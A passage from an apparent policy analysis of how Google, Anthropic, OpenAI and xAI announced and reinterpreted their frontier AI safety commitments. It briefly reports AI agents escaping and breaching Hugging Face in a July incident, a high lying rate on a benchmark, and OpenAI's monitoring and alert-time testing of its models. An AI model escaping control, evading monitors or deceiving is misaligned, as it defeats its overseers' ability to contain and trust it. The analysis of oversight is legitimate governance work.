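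The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of its upgraded Deep Think. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had also done further safety tests, which confirmed that it could safely launch the upgrade. The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this new model, so people had used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro.

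The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. A higher score on abstract puzzles also doesn't show that a model has become better at helping someone make a weapon. However, Google's commitment depends on an increase in performance, dangerous or not, and nearly tripling a score seems material. The earlier evaluation also gave little reassurance about a much stronger system. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "highly uncertain".

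Google made clear in its second answer that it had done some further testing, but it did not say what it had tested or whether it thought the framework required the testing. It could have avoided much of the dispute by naming the underlying model on the day of release and explaining how it had applied the rule. A duty to announce policy changes would not have required Google to do this, because it had not changed its policy.

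Other developers have also decided that a commitment did not cover a particular release, which can narrow the commitment without changing its text. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

### Version 3.0 and the Pentagon

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on Tuesday 24 February 2026, during a confrontation with the US Department of Defense. That week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until Friday to roll back the company's AI safeguards or risk losing a $200 million contract, according to Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN report, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. The Pentagon also threatened to put Anthropic on what was effectively a government blacklist.

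Readers could see that Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause, but could not tell whether Hegseth's ultimatum had influenced the decision. CNN's headline mentioned both events, but its reporters wrote that it was "not clear" whether they were related. An Anthropic spokesperson did not immediately respond to CNN. The reporters presented the new policy mainly as a response to competition, while Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, suggested to *Time* that the company had acted more for the sake of safety.

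Most of the evidence suggests that the ultimatum did not cause the revision. Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for it for a year. The Pentagon also wanted something different, and removing a promise to pause training did not provide it. A source familiar with the meeting told CNN that Anthropic would not drop its concerns about AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The revision also did not keep Anthropic off the blacklist, which was still in place when the company expanded a deal with another part of the government in the autumn, according to a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

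Anthropic cited Washington's hostility to regulation as a reason for the rewrite, so politics played some part. The long drafting process explains the wording better than it explains the choice of date.

Anthropic could have removed most of the suspicion by publishing a draft in January, because nobody could have blamed the ultimatum for a text that was already public. Readers might still have wondered about earlier discussions with the Pentagon, which a draft could not have ruled out.

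### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

When OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, it left the existing version in force. Two weeks later, it used that version's definition to classify Astra as Critical. But OpenAI had also introduced new requirements outside the framework, so its rules were spread across several publications.

| Date | What OpenAI said it would do | Where to find it |
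|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| 28 May 2026 | Withhold a model from release while its remaining risk is unacceptable | OpenAI's compliance document |
| 18 August 2026 | Monitor reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of Astra's work with tools | Constantin's report on the announcement |
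| 1 September 2026 | Apply stronger safeguards to Astra as a Critical model | OpenAI's post on Astra |
| 18 November 2026 | Review a model's safety before it advances to the next stage | OpenAI's post on managing risk |

Under its August monitoring rule, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power required. The rule had applied to Astra's work with tools since 7 August, eleven days before the public learned of it. Few people would object to that delay, because the company was adding a safeguard.

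OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold when it announced the rewrite. Axios reported that a significant number of projects involving Astra or cybersecurity remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. Outsiders knew of this standard but could not read it in the framework.

By late October, OpenAI was monitoring all reinforcement learning on its frontier models, all evaluations of them and its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool, according to Business Today. To test the monitoring system, the company replayed its records of the July break-in and found that the system would have alerted staff about half an hour after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood, but the result supports the argument for improving safeguards before the policy text is ready.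 The drawback is that OpenAI could later reduce the monitoring without editing its framework.

OpenAI said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. It attributed the rewrite to its models approaching or reaching thresholds in a document mostly dating from 2023. More than three months later, it had not published a new numbered version, but it had announced further measures. One of them, Control Room, is a way to track and stop AI workloads and appears on OpenAI's *Safety* page.

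The old text had already caused a dispute about the July models. Calvin and Johnston thought those models met the definition of Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt their development. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this and said it would publish a technical report. In September, it called Astra the first model it had placed at Critical, which implies it had placed neither July model there.

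Johnston conceded that the definition was open to dispute. It requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and he was unsure whether the flaws used in July were serious enough. OpenAI repeated this phrase in the top cyber tier of its compliance document, so the same dispute could now arise under California law. OpenAI could settle this in the new framework by stating which kinds of flaw a model must be able to find.

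### Which problems earlier notice would solve

The five cases involve four kinds of uncertainty, and some cases involve more than one.

| What outsiders could not tell | Where it arose | Effect of earlier notice | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules applied | OpenAI's rewrite | Would remove most of the doubt | One dated text containing all the interim rules |
| What the words meant | GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think, the Critical threshold | Would give readers a chance to find the ambiguity | Clearer drafting, and an independent ruling where people still disagree |
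| Whether the company had met a rule or moved it | Claude Opus 4, Deep Think | Would help little | An independent check of the facts |
| Why the company moved a rule | Claude Opus 4, version 3.0 | Would rule out later events as the cause | Dated records of the decision |

Doubt about which rules apply is the easiest kind to remove, because the company knows which ones do. Even before finishing its rewrite, OpenAI could have published a short supplement in August listing the temporary requirements and the parts of version 2 they replaced.

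Giving readers more time helps less when the wording is vague. OpenAI's rule on High models had been public for almost ten months when the company said it had noticed the ambiguity. Examples might have exposed the problem sooner. If OpenAI had described how the rule applied to a model with strong cyber skills but little autonomy, readers would have known that it did not intend to require the safeguards in that case.

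Numerical limits do not always prevent these disputes either. In August 2025, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. xAI had not made clear which models the limit covered.

When a rule is unclear, the developer has an interest in choosing the less demanding interpretation. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a dispute over what the rule means before a release. Until one exists, developers could borrow a principle from contract law, under which courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. A developer would follow the stricter interpretation until it published a clarification. OpenAI would then have had to either clarify its framework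 before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex or apply the safeguards. This approach could occasionally require a safeguard that nobody intended, but the developer could avoid that by publishing a few sentences in advance.

An independent check is more useful when a policy's wording is clear but the facts needed to judge compliance are secret. For Claude Opus 4, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could have reported whether the company met the old security standard and roughly what share of employees the exception covered, without revealing how the security worked. METR did not have such access in May 2025, though the arrangement it reached with Anthropic in October 2026 might allow it to answer similar questions.

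A company's motives for changing its policy are the hardest to establish. In April 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems approached them. But a company has good reason to re-examine a rule when a model is about to trigger it, because that is when mistakes in the rule show up. Dated drafts and minutes would help an evaluator tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or giving a risk lower priority, especially if they showed that it began the revision before it had the test results.

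### Consequences so far

None of the five cases is known to have led to a fine, lawsuit or official finding over the wording or timing of a policy change. The accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex came closest to enforcement, but California has not announced any action over it. The state's later subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI concern the July break-in and how the company tested its models.

The small penalties under SB 53 may be one reason disputes like these have had little effect. Gallagher compares the maximum fine of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation at the time. For a person worth $730,000, a proportionate fine would be one dollar. The lack of a penalty is also weak evidence that a company complied, because an investigation may be confidential and the law was only weeks old when The Midas Project made its accusation.

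Anthropic's trouble with the Pentagon, though commercially serious, followed from the company's position on military uses of AI. There is no evidence that the Pentagon objected to version 3.0 or to how Anthropic announced it. There is also no evidence that customers left any of the three companies over these disputes.

There is similarly little evidence that rivals changed their conduct. After version 3.0, the only hint that they did is the timing of Meta's looser release rule. No developer is on record as adopting OpenAI's interpretation of its own misalignment rule or citing Google's treatment of Deep Think as a precedent.

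Public questions produced some information. Google mentioned its additional safety evaluations only after The Midas Project followed up. OpenAI had already given its interpretation in the system card, but the accusation led it to defend that interpretation publicly and describe its evidence. These results were modest and depended on someone noticing a problem and asking about it.

Unclear notice can also harm a company that has followed its rules. OpenAI had to answer an allegation of lawbreaking within a week of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune later changed its headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim. If OpenAI has described its intended meaning accurately, it could have avoided much of this by correcting the framework before the release.

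Outsiders probably have doubts more often than the five cases suggest. One critic of Anthropic's May 2025 change wrote that he had kept other specific concerns about AI companies to himself because this kind of scrutiny takes so much time.
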